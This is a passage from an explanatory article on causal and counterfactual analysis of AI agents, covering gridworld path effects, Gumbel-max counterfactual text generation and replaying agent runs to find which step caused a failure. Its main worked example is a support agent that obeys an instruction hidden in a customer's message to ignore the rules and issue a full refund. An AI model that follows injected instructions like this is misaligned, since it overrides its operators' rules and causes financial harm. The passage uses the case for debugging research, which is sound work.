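| Key taken, door set to open | 0.513 | 0.996 |
| Reward, door observed closed | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| Reward, door observed open | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Agent A takes the key in about half of the runs with an open door, so it is less selective than the description suggests. But unlike agent B, it does respond to whether the door is open.

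The researchers compute the effect of the door through the key by chaining the two steps:

```
f(d)  =  Σ_k  P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) · P(K = k | do(D = d))

Agent A:  f(closed) = 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978
          f(open)   = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744
```

Because the key has only two values, the difference equals the effect of the key on the reward multiplied by the effect of the door on the key. For agent A, the rounded figures give 0.482 × 0.485 = 0.234, and the researchers report 0.2338. For agent B, the rounded figures give 0.659 × 0.002 = 0.0013, and they report 0.0014. They conclude that A uses the path from the door through the key to the reward, and that in B the door has no influence on whether the agent takes the key.

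B's 0.334 is less reliable than the other figures because B almost always takes the key, which left hardly any undisturbed runs without it. If doors are closed half the time, B's two figures for runs without the key imply a success rate of about 0 with a closed door and 0.667 with an open one. A flat prior gives exactly 0.667 after one success in one run, (1 + 1) / (1 + 2). B's true success rate without the key may be much higher. The path effect would still be close to zero, because the door barely changes how often B takes the key.

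### What the 0.2338 measures

The formula intervenes on the key but leaves the door at its natural value on the direct path. The probability P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) is therefore an average over open and closed doors in their usual proportions. The 0.2338 combines closed-door cases, where the key is useful, with open-door cases, where it is not.

Simple arithmetic can separate them if we assume that half of the doors are closed and that a closed door without a key never gives a reward. Agent A's success rates would then be:

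| | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Key taken | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Key not taken | 0 | 0.994 |

These four numbers are calculated rather than measured. They imply success rates in undisturbed runs of 0.974 with the key and 0.990 without it, close to the published rates of 0.974 and 0.989.

Closing the door raises the probability that A takes the key by 0.485. With the door held closed, the effect through the key is 0.485 × 0.962, or about 0.47. It would be just over 0.48 if an agent with the key never failed. With the door held open, the effect is 0.485 × 0.002, or about 0.001, and the average of the two is 0.234. If only one door in ten were closed, the same agent would have a path effect of about 0.05, so the published number depends on the mix of doors as well as on the agent.

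Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017) call this type of effect a "population intervention indirect effect" in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*. It compares the actual average outcome with what the average would be if the mediator behaved as it does under one fixed exposure, while the exposure kept its natural value. For agent A, with an open door as the fixed exposure, the effect is 0.977 − 0.744 = 0.233, which is how much success A would lose if it took the key only as often as it does with open doors, while the doors stayed as they are. With a closed door as the fixed exposure, the effect is 0.977 − 0.978 = −0.001. The DeepMind figure is the difference between these two effects.

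Psychology researchers have long multiplied two regression coefficients to estimate the effect along a path. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, explain that in linear models the product generally matches a causal indirect effect only under strict conditions. One condition is that the mediator's effect does not depend on the exposure, and the key-door room clearly violates it. They recommend deciding which effect answers the research question before choosing how to calculate it.

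### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the main alternatives as comparisons with a reference value, here an open door. Let R(d, k) be the reward with the door in state d and the key decision k, and let K(d) be the decision the agent would make with the door in state d. With E for the average over runs:

```
total effect       E[R(closed, K(closed))]  −  E[R(open, K(open))]
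controlled direct  E[R(closed, k)]          −  E[R(open, k)]
natural direct     E[R(closed, K(open))]    −  E[R(open, K(open))]
natural indirect   E[R(open, K(closed))]    −  E[R(open, K(open))]
```

The values below for agent A use the four success rates calculated above, except for the total effect, which comes directly from the published figures.

| Effect of closing the door | Question it answers | Agent A |
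|---|---|---|
| Total | How much does success change overall? | −0.035 |
| Controlled direct, key taken | How much does it change if the agent always has the key? | −0.034 |
| Controlled direct, key not taken | How much does it change if the agent never has the key? | −0.994 |
| Natural direct | How much would it change if the agent took the key only as often as with an open door? | −0.50 |
| Natural indirect | What would A gain by behaving as if the door were closed while it was open? | 0.001 |

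Pearl's natural indirect effect is almost zero because it is computed with the door at its reference value, open, where the key is useless. Fulcher and colleagues use the same name for the effect computed with the exposure, here the door, at its new value, closed. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) also follows the second convention and traces it to Robins and Greenland, who called this quantity the total indirect effect. The two conventions agree in linear models, but for agent A they give 0.001 and 0.47, so an analyst has to state which value of the door they held fixed.

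If A ignored the door when deciding about the key, its success in rooms with closed doors would fall by 0.47. This is the relevant number for a developer who wants to know whether A's response to closed doors is useful. Pearl's natural indirect effect corresponds to showing the agent a closed door while the real one is open, then restoring the true view once the agent has decided about the key. Pearl gives the similar example of a firm that bluffs a competitor into believing the firm has made a certain decision.

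### Computing natural effects in a simulator

Natural effects are hard to estimate in studies of people. The natural direct effect requires knowing what each person would have done under one condition and then making them do it under the other. Pearl notes that this would mean testing the same people twice, which is rarely feasible. Researchers rely on assumptions instead. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four, three of which essentially require the exposure and the mediator to be as good as random once the analyst adjusts for the measured background variables.

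The fourth assumption is cross-world independence, which here means that the agent's success with a given door and key is independent of the decision it would have made with the other door. No person is ever in both situations. *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) repeats Wen and colleagues' point that such an assumption is untestable.

These assumptions can fail even in a gridworld. The door is random, but whether the agent picks up the key depends on its own actions. If the key lies on the way to the door, the agent may pick it up by accident, and the same layout may also make the reward easier to reach. Runs with and without the key would then also differ in how easy the reward is to reach.

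A simulator offers a way around both problems, because it can run the same episode twice:

```
for each seed:
    run 1: door open; record whether the agent takes the key, and the reward
    run 2: same seed, door closed; force the key decision from run 1,
           and record the reward
```

The natural direct effect is the average reward in run 2 minus the average reward in run 1. This requires no assumption about confounding, because both runs share the same layout and random numbers. Forcing the decision still needs care, because if the analyst makes the key impossible to pick up, the agent may spend the rest of the episode trying. If later steps draw fresh random numbers, as they usually do in language-model agents, one pair of runs shows only one of many possible continuations.

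The same procedure works for longer paths. Pearl describes a graph with two mediators in which the effect along one particular path cannot be computed from observed or interventional probabilities, even without confounding. But an analyst with a simulator can record the value each variable takes in one run and feed it into another.

### When two effects cancel

Agent A gets the reward in 96.0% of runs with a closed door and 99.5% of runs with an open one. The difference is small because two effects of closing the door nearly cancel. Closing it would lower A's success rate by about 50 percentage points if A did not change its behaviour, but A also takes the key more often, which raises the rate by about 47 points. Pearl cites a medical case of the same kind, in which a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves encourage thrombosis.

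Cancelling effects are a problem for methods that learn a causal graph from observation. These methods generally assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph's structure requires it. If the door and the reward look independent, the method leaves out the arrow between them. An analyst needs about 280 runs for each state of the door to detect a difference between 0.960 and 0.995 with 80% power. With 50 runs for each state, the method would probably miss the difference.

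Sorting the runs by whether A took the key doesn't help much. Among runs with the key, the calculated success rates are 0.962 and 0.996, again a small difference. Among runs without it, the door is practically always open, so the data lack the closed-door runs that would reveal the door's direct effect. The key also looks unimportant. A succeeds slightly less often with the key (0.974) than without it (0.989), because A takes the key mainly when the door is closed. A graph learned from a modest number of undisturbed runs could therefore miss both arrows into the reward and include only the one from the door to the key.

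Kennaway (2015) argues in *When causation does not imply correlation* that the usual defence of faithfulness, that two effects would cancel exactly only by a remarkable coincidence, fails for control systems. A thermostat, for example, is designed to cancel the weather's effect on room temperature. In one of his simulations, a disturbance acted directly on the variable that a controller was keeping constant, but its correlation with that variable was only 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero. The disturbance affected the controller's output only through that variable, yet its correlation with the output was −0.999.

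Agent A works like a crude controller, with the door as the disturbance and the key as its response. If an agent dealt perfectly with closed doors, there would be no association between the door and the reward. The better an agent is at overcoming obstacles, the less an analyst can learn about those obstacles from its success rate.

To solve the problem, the analyst has to hold the key fixed while varying the door, as in leave-one-out causal discovery, so that the agent cannot compensate. Under the assumptions above, closing the door reduces A's success without the key from 0.994 to 0. Forcing the door alone would only reproduce the total effect of −0.035, because the door was already random.

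## Asking what the agent would have done

The natural effects in the key-door room depend on what an agent would have done in the same episode if the door had been in the other state. A developer might ask a similar counterfactual question after an accident, such as whether a robot that hit a shelf would have stopped if its path had been better lit.

### Inference, change and prediction

Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. The analyst first infers the noise terms from what happened in the run, then changes one variable by intervention, and finally computes the outcome from the changed equations while keeping the inferred noise. The analyst can seldom determine the noise fully from a run, so the first step usually gives a probability distribution over the noise terms, and the answer is then a probability too.

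In the warehouse example, the first step was to infer from the red lamp that the aisle was blocked. An interventional query doesn't need this step, because it concerns a new run with newly sampled noise.

### The gated-room experiment

Déletang and colleagues apply the three steps to an agent that the analyst cannot rerun. This happens when an agent acts in the real world, or when a company restricts access to its system and the analyst has only one recorded run. In their "gated-room" environment, two identical rooms each contain a red and a green reward. Either the left or the right gate opens at random, and the episode ends when the agent takes a reward. An unknown agent takes the red reward with the left gate open, and the analyst wants to know which reward it would have taken if the right gate had been open.

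The hidden fact here is the agent's preference. The researchers estimated how each type behaves from the red-trained and green-trained agents mentioned earlier, and gave the two preferences equal starting probabilities. Their published results imply that each agent takes its preferred colour with a probability of 0.996, whichever gate is open. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the unknown agent prefers red:

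```
0.5 × 0.996 / (0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.004)  =  0.996
```

After switching the gate in the model, the probability that it would have taken red is:

```
0.996 × 0.996  +  0.004 × 0.004  =  0.992
```

The first product covers an agent that prefers red and takes it again. The second covers an agent that prefers green, took red by mistake, and would also have made a mistake at the other gate. As in the other experiments, 0.996 may be the highest possible estimate, in which case the agents made no mistakes.

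The answer depends on which agents the unknown one might be. The table keeps the same observation and error rate but changes the assumed population:

| Assumed population | Probability that the agent prefers red | Probability that it would have taken red |
|---|---|---|
| Half prefer red, half prefer green | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| 1% prefer red, 99% prefer green | 0.716 | 0.714 |
| Equal thirds: prefer red, prefer green, choose at random | 0.664 | 0.828 |
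| Equal thirds: prefer red, prefer green, take red on the left and green on the right | 0.499 | 0.499 |

Only the first row comes from the DeepMind report. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst cannot make meaningful counterfactual claims without a suitable reference population. The single recorded run does not show whether the population is suitable.

### Dawid's objection, and replay

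The statistician Philip Dawid rejects counterfactuals more generally. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he objects that nobody can observe them and that conclusions may depend on untestable assumptions about them. He takes the same position in *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is* (2020), where he treats causal inference as part of ordinary decision theory and suggests renaming it "assisted decision making". The DeepMind researchers cite Dawid and concede that counterfactuals like the one in the gated room cannot be verified empirically.

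Pearl (2000), in *Comment*, replied that counterfactuals are shorthand for predictions. Suppose someone takes an aspirin and their headache goes away. If the headache would have persisted without the aspirin, aspirin should also help this person next time. Repeated trials can test this if the person does not change in the meantime. Pearl's defence works for the gated room if the analyst can test the same agent again, because a preference for red would carry over to new episodes with the right gate open. It does not work for anything peculiar to the original episode, such as a chance slip.

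An analyst with a simulator can also account for chance slips. The analyst restores the saved state and seed, opens the other gate and lets the agent continue with the same random draws as in the original episode. This requires no reference population, and anyone with the program can check the result. But the result also depends on how the program turns random numbers into actions. A second program with the same action probabilities might use its random numbers differently, so its replay could end differently.

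### Two agents that behave alike in every experiment

In an invented version of the gated room, the red reward is on the left side of the left room and on the right side of the right room. Two agents each toss a fair coin at the start of every episode. The "colour agent" takes red on heads and green on tails. The "side agent" takes the left-hand reward on heads and the right-hand one on tails.

| Coin and open gate | Colour agent takes | Side agent takes |
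|---|---|---|
| Heads, left gate | Red | Red |
| Heads, right gate | Red | Green |
| Tails, left gate | Green | Green |
| Tails, right gate | Green | Red |

Both agents take red half the time at either gate, whether the gate opens by chance or the analyst opens it. Forcing an agent to take a particular reward does not affect the gate, which opened earlier. The two models therefore agree on every observational and interventional probability for the gate and the reward.

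Suppose an agent took red when the left gate was open. The coin must have come up heads, whichever agent it was. If the right gate had been open instead, the colour agent would certainly have taken red and the side agent green.

Pearl's reply to Dawid gives the general pattern behind this example. When a cause and its effect have two values each, the noise can only select one of four responses: always 0, always 1, copy the cause, or reverse it. The colour agent is an equal mixture of the two constant responses, and the side agent is an equal mixture of copying and reversing. Experiments with fresh noise reveal only the average effect for each value of the cause, which is the same for both mixtures.

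Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove with their causal hierarchy theorem that such cases are normal. For almost all structural causal models, information about association does not determine all the answers about intervention, and information about intervention does not determine all the answers about counterfactuals. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model picked at random from a continuous range would practically never be one. A fully deterministic agent is an exception. If it takes red with probability 1 at either gate, it would certainly have taken red at the other one. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a related theorem using topology instead of measure. Both theorems imply that causal inference nearly always needs assumptions as well as data.

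### Bounding the answer

An analyst who doesn't want to assume a particular kind of noise can calculate the range of answers that the experiments allow. Let p be the probability that the agent takes red when the left gate is open, and q the probability when the right gate is open. If the gate opens at random and the agent took red on the left, the probability that it would also have taken red on the right lies between these limits:

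```
lowest:   max(0, p + q − 1) / p
highest:  min(p, q) / p
```

For the two coin-tossing agents, the range runs from 0 to 1, so the experiments don't narrow the answer at all. If p and q are both 0.9, it runs from 0.89 to 1. The more predictable an agent is, the less its noise matters. Applying the limits separately to each type of agent in DeepMind's gated room gives an overall range of 0.992 to 1. The published answer is at the bottom of this range because the calculation treats mistakes at the two gates as independent. The noise therefore matters much less in that experiment than the choice of population.

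Even critics of counterfactuals may accept bounds. Pearl notes that Dawid considered one set legitimate: the bounds Balke and Pearl derived for a treatment's effect in clinical trials where patients do not always comply. Those bounds concern average effects rather than individual cases, but Pearl points out that the extreme values come from models in which each patient responds deterministically.

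An additional assumption can reduce the range to a single value. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) discusses monotonicity, a common assumption for causes and effects with two values. Under monotonicity, a change that makes an outcome at least as likely overall never prevents that outcome in an individual run. This assumption selects the highest value in the range above. It holds for the colour agent but not for the side agent.

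### The Gumbel-max model

Most agents choose among more than two actions, and Oberst and Sontag knew of no equivalent assumption for that case. They proposed a model of the noise behind a random choice. For each possible outcome j with probability p_j, the model draws a random number g_j from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of p_j. The outcome with the highest total wins:

```
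g_j     =  −log(−log u_j),   with u_j drawn uniformly between 0 and 1
choice  =  the j with the largest value of  log p_j + g_j
```

This procedure selects each outcome with exactly the probability p_j. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst keeps the numbers g_j, replaces the probabilities with those that hold after the change, and sees which outcome is now selected. If nobody recorded the g_j, the analyst can draw many sets of them and use only those that would have produced the observed choice.

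The Gumbel-max model has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose that outcome i occurred, and that the change turns the probabilities p into p′. Another outcome j can then replace i only if its probability has grown by a larger factor:

```
p′_j / p_j  >  p′_i / p_i
```

The reason is that the g_j stay fixed. Outcome i had the highest total before the change, so j can overtake it only by gaining on it.

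Oberst and Sontag also give an example with four outcomes, which we can think of as four exits from a room. The agent takes exits 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. A change to the room would make these probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The agent took exit 2 in the original room. Which exit would it have taken in the changed room?

Another way to make a random choice is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per exit, each as long as that exit's probability, and pick a point at random. Since the agent took exit 2, the point must have been between 0.25 and 0.5 if the segments were in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. After the change, that stretch belongs to exit 3. Swapping the segments for exits 3 and 4 leaves the probabilities the same, but the stretch then belongs to exit 4.

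| How the agent makes random choices | Exit it would have taken |
|---|---|
| Segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Exit 3, with certainty |
| Segments in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Exit 4, with certainty |
| Gumbel-max | Exit 2 with probability 0.77, exit 4 with probability 0.23 |

The last row is calculated from the Gumbel-max formulas. All three methods would produce the same frequencies in any experiment. The answer "exit 3" seems odd, because the change makes exit 3 less likely and leaves exit 2 as likely as before. Counterfactual stability excludes this answer, but no data on the agent's choices could show that the agent doesn't work that way. Haugh and Singal have also argued that the suitability of counterfactual stability depends on the application, and have found cases where it permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

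Oberst and Sontag used their model to look for faults in a treatment policy for simulated patients with sepsis. They learned a model of the patients from 1,000 recorded cases, deliberately leaving out glucose levels, and derived the policy from it. By standard estimates, this policy was better than the one in the records, but it was actually worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic, but it identified individual cases to check. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. Checking one of these records showed that the model's prediction was wrong, because the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

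### Counterfactual text from language models

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same method applies. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built Gumbel-max sampling into two models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. The Gumbel-max model therefore describes how these programs actually choose tokens and does not have to be assumed. The researchers save the state of the random-number generator at every token, so they can change one token and regenerate the rest of the text with the original noise. Regenerating it with fresh noise would answer an interventional question instead of a counterfactual one.

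The researchers tested this on replies to 2,000 prompts, changing one token in the first half of each reply and, separately, one in the second half. The regenerated text was closer to the original when they reused the saved noise than when they used fresh noise. In one example, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds treasure and loses everything. When they renamed her Maeve and kept the noise, the story began the same way but ended happily. Only the name can have caused this difference, because nothing else changed.

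The researchers also had the models invent people for a census and then changed each person's sex. Most of the men Llama invented would have earned the same or less if they had been women, and most of the women would have earned the same or more if they had been men. The median incomes of men and women in the original data were identical. The number of individuals who would have earned less depends on the noise model, but the average effect does not, because averaging a counterfactual over all runs gives the interventional result.

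If nobody saved the noise, the analyst can infer it from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2024) presents an algorithm for this and uses it to show how a given sentence would have read after an intervention on the model, such as a change to its internal representations.

Stability can be misleading when a language model acts as an agent. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel-max method always increases the counterfactual probability of the token that the model originally chose. In the example with the exits, it raises the probability of exit 2 from 0.25 to 0.77. But the same token can stand for different actions. Suppose an agent chooses tool A, a search engine, with probability 0.6 and tool B, a calculator, with probability 0.4, and it answers "A". If we swap the labels and the agent's preferences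 between the tools stay the same, "A" now means the calculator and has a probability of 0.4. But the Gumbel-max method gives "A" a counterfactual probability of 0.67, which implies that an agent that chose to search would probably have used the calculator if the labels had been different.

### Counterfactual reports from a language-model agent

An agent's run also depends on its environment, whose noise the analyst usually can't record. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) address this problem for an agent that manages a mobile network. An operator types a request, such as one to configure a 5G base station. The agent, built on Llama 3 8B-Instruct, turns the request into settings, receives measurements of data rates and delays, and writes a report. The operator may then ask what the report would have contained if the request had been different.

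The agent uses Gumbel-max sampling, so the researchers know its own noise. To infer the network's noise, they trained a neural network on runs of a simplified simulator. Their method replays the agent on the new request with its original noise, runs the simulator with the inferred network noise, and has the agent write a new report.

They tested the method on a detailed emulator that stood in for the real network. Rerunning the emulator with the new request and the same seed provided the true counterfactual. They compared their method with two alternatives that ignore the original run, one using the emulator and the other using the simulator:

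| Result over 100 test cases | Counterfactual method | Fresh run on the emulator | Fresh run on the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, data rate | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Mean absolute error, delay | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Report judged closest to the true one | 92% | 8% | 0% |

GPT-4 judged the reports. The counterfactual method did better than a fresh run on the emulator even though it used only the simplified simulator. The right noise evidently mattered more here than an accurate model of the network, though the method's errors did fall when the researchers made the simulator more realistic.

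The method can also produce a set of reports instead of one. It draws several values of the inferred network noise, writes a report for each, and keeps those that are good enough and different enough from each other. The researchers used 150 cases with known answers to set the thresholds for keeping reports and for stopping. The operator chooses how often the set may lack an adequate report, and the thresholds keep the failure rate below that limit with high probability. In tests on the other 150 cases, this rate stayed close to the limit.

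The guarantee for these sets applies to cases like those used for calibration, whereas the bounds for the gated room cover every possible kind of noise. It also relies on a language model to classify reports as adequate or inadequate. Calibration requires true counterfactuals, which the researchers could obtain only because an emulator can repeat a run with the same seed. A live network can't repeat the same few seconds of radio conditions and traffic, so an operator would have to calibrate on an emulator and assume that the emulator resembles the network closely enough.

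## Replaying a language-model agent's run with one step changed

When a language-model agent fails, its developers usually have a full transcript and want to know which step caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source program for finding that step by experiment. The program changes one step of the recorded run, reruns the agent from there many times, and counts how often the failure recurs.

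### A run as a structural causal model

The agent's memory state is now a text, the context. It contains the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools, and everything it has written or read so far. A run then has four kinds of variable:

```
context       s_k  =  s_{k-1} + a_{k-1} + o_{k-1}    ("+" appends text)
action        a_k  ~  π(a | s_k)
tool result   o_k  =  what the environment returns after a_k
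outcome       y    =  Y(whole run), a score from 0 to 1
```

The policy π is the language model with its sampling settings. The developer supplies the function Y, which might give 1 if the agent paid a wrongful refund and 0 otherwise. Each action depends on the whole context, so an arrow runs from every earlier action and tool result to every later action. The graph therefore doesn't exclude any earlier step as a cause of a later action, and only interventions can show which steps matter.

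In Shah's main example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The program offers five operations on such a run:

| Operation at step k | What changes | Question it could answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the action | The agent draws its action again from the same context | Might the agent have decided differently? |
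| Force an action | The analyst writes the action | Would the agent have stuck to a refusal? |
| Replace a tool result | The analyst writes what the tool returned | Would it have refunded an order marked "already refunded"? |
| Edit the context | The analyst changes the earlier text | Would it have refunded without the hidden instruction? |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over from step k | Would a different model have refunded from here? |

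Forcing an action or a tool result replaces one equation, as do(X = x) does in the maze. Resampling from a step keeps every equation and only redraws the noise, so Shah calls it the null intervention. It shows how much the outcome depended on chance from that step onwards.

### Finding the step that settled the outcome

The step that needs fixing is often earlier than the one that does the harm. In the refund run, the call to the refund tool only carries out a decision made one step earlier. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several agents had to count the films shared by two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. Correcting the total at step 19 would leave the misreading at step 16 in place.

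Shah's basic test resamples each step in turn and keeps the steps before it as recorded. The trap is that the agent then takes every later step again too. Suppose the support agent always looks up the order in the same way, decides to refund in 60% of draws, and calls the refund tool 98% of the time once it has decided to. These numbers are invented:

| Step resampled | Probability of a refund | Change from the recorded run | Rise from keeping this step as recorded |
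|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 0.59 | −0.41 | 0 |
| 2. Decide to refund | 0.59 | −0.41 | 0.39 |
| 3. Call the refund tool | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lookup has no influence on the refund, but it appears to matter as much as the decision because resampling it also lets the agent decide again.

Shah's solution is to pick the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, redrawing no longer rescues the run. With 20 runs per step, this rule would almost certainly pick step 2 here, because at most one or two of the runs from step 3 would avoid the refund. With 1,000 runs, about twenty would avoid it, the interval would exclude zero, and the rule would pick step 3, so more data would make the answer worse. One remedy is to require a minimum effect, such as 0.1. Another is to subtract each probability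 in the table from the one below it, as in the last column, which singles out the decision however many runs there are.

The rule also works only if the agent's choices are somewhat random. If the hidden instruction made the agent refund every time, resampling any step would have no effect, so the rule would pick out no step. To find the cause, the analyst would have to force a refusal or delete the instruction.

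### Splitting the credit when a failure needs two errors

Some failures occur only if two steps both go wrong, for instance when an agent misreads an amount and then skips the check that would have caught it. Shah tested this case on an artificial three-step model in which the third step is irrelevant. The published total effect of 1 − q² = 0.91 implies that each of the other two steps goes wrong with probability q = 0.3. Both went wrong in the recorded run. If v is the probability of failure when the program keeps certain steps as recorded and redraws the rest, then:

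```
v(neither)  =  0.3 × 0.3  =  0.09
v(first)    =  0.3
v(second)   =  0.3
v(both)     =  1
```

Resampling the second step lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. Resampling the first step also redraws the second, and lowers the probability of failure to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. The two effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing the whole run lowers the probability by only 0.91, so the single-step test counts part of the effect twice. The latest-step rule would assign all the blame to the second step.

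The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages what each step adds over every order in which the steps could be fixed. For the first step this gives:

```
½ · [v(first) − v(neither)]  +  ½ · [v(both) − v(second)]
    =  ½ · 0.21  +  ½ · 0.70  =  0.455
```

The second step gets the same share, and the shares add up to 0.91. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps, and its estimates for all three steps add up to 0.909. The irrelevant step must therefore have received between 0.01 and 0.03 through sampling error.

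A run of twenty steps has more than a million possible sets of steps to keep, so the program samples random orders within a fixed budget. Some of the runs may make little sense. If the agent's redrawn decision is to refuse but the program keeps the recorded refund call, the later steps follow a history the agent would hardly ever produce by itself.

*Causal Agent Replay* is a short preprint by a single author, Shah, who validated the estimates only on synthetic models with known answers. These tests confirm that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold, but they do not measure how often the program correctly identifies the step that caused a real agent's failure.

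### Hosted models, real tools and unreliable judges

A replay is informative only if the restored run behaves as the original would have. Models hosted on company servers can give different replies to the same text even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable token. The servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding errors. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting. Shah observed that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replays exactly. For other models, the program reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones, and the analyst has to compare large groups of runs rather than single runs.

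Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that Shah gives no figure for this match rate, and that comparable replay methods don't measure theirs either. They tested their own snapshots in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A script, not a language model, chose the actions. Of 24 restored runs, 9 differed from the original at a 5% tool failure rate and 20 differed at a 20% rate. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided the failures. Once the snapshots included that position, all 24 runs matched.

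Only a step-by-step comparison with the original run revealed this fault. Comparing restored copies with each other would have missed it, because all five copies from the same snapshot started from the same wrong position and always agreed. The final scores never changed, so checking them would not have revealed it either.

Tools that act on the world cause a different problem, since every replay of the refund run would pay out real money. Shah leaves such tools out of scope and uses mock tools. Recorded results can replace a tool only while the agent makes the same calls as in the original run. If the agent refuses the refund and asks a manager for approval instead, the recording contains no reply to that request, and the analyst needs a simulator.

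Editing the context can also make it contradict the environment. Suppose an agent deleted a file by mistake and the analyst removes that step from the transcript. The file is still missing, so the replay measures only the direct effect of the changed text on the agent's behaviour. To measure the total effect of the mistake, the analyst has to restart the run from a point before the deletion.

Many developers use a language model to judge outcomes, and its errors can make the latest-step rule pick the wrong step. Suppose a judge misses 10% of wrongful refunds. Rewriting the confirmation message can't undo the refund, but the judge would report a refund in only about 90 of 100 such runs. The interval would exclude zero, so the rule would attribute the refund to the confirmation. Shah recommends scoring outcomes by fixed rules wherever possible. For the refund, such a rule could check the payment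 record.

### Attributing failures from the transcript

Most research on failure attribution tries to find the responsible step by reading the transcript, without rerunning anything. The standard benchmark, Who&When, was introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together on real-world questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled these by discussion.

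The benchmark defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. Shah's rule defines it as the latest step at which a new draw could still have done so. In the two-error example, the decisive step is the first error under the benchmark's definition and the second under Shah's rule, so the two methods can disagree even when both work perfectly.

According to *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026), 126 of the runs come from automatically generated systems and average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built system and average 51.6 steps. In 2025, the best of three methods based on the language model GPT-4o found the decisive step in 14.2% of cases, averaged over both kinds of system. Picking a step at random would have found it in 19% of the short runs and 4% of the long ones.

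Accuracy has since risen considerably. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, have a model draw a graph of what each step took from earlier ones. The model then works backwards from the visible symptom and checks each link against the log. Deng and colleagues also trace dependencies between steps, using the model GLM-5.2. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, train a small network on the internal activations of a language model that reads the log.

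| Share of decisive steps found | Generated systems | Hand-built system | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the longest step | 18.2% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o reading the whole log (2025) | 13.5% | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 reading the whole log | 46.4% | 22.4% | 38.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |
| Bakish and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% | 47.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | not reported | not reported | 52.7% |

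The combined figures in the last column are calculated from the two parts, except in the bottom row and the row for Jin and colleagues. Much of the progress comes from better models, since Opus 5 does far better than GPT-4o at the same simple task. But on the long runs, Opus 5 without a graph barely beats always naming the longest step.

Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures of customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark scored by the final state of a database. They looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal, and found one in only 66 cases (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while the task was still achievable. The usual convention is to label the point where the agent gave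 up, so always naming the last step was right 96% of the time in one set of retail tasks.

Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, replays the start of a run and inserts one error, so the responsible step is known in advance. It has 12,326 labels produced by this intervention. Deng and colleagues find the right step in 80.3% of 300 sampled text runs, compared with 52.7% on the original benchmark. The inserted errors may be easier to spot than agents' own errors.

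### Changing the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text becomes part of the context, so an analyst can change a sentence of it and let the model continue. The result shows whether the sentence influenced the decision.

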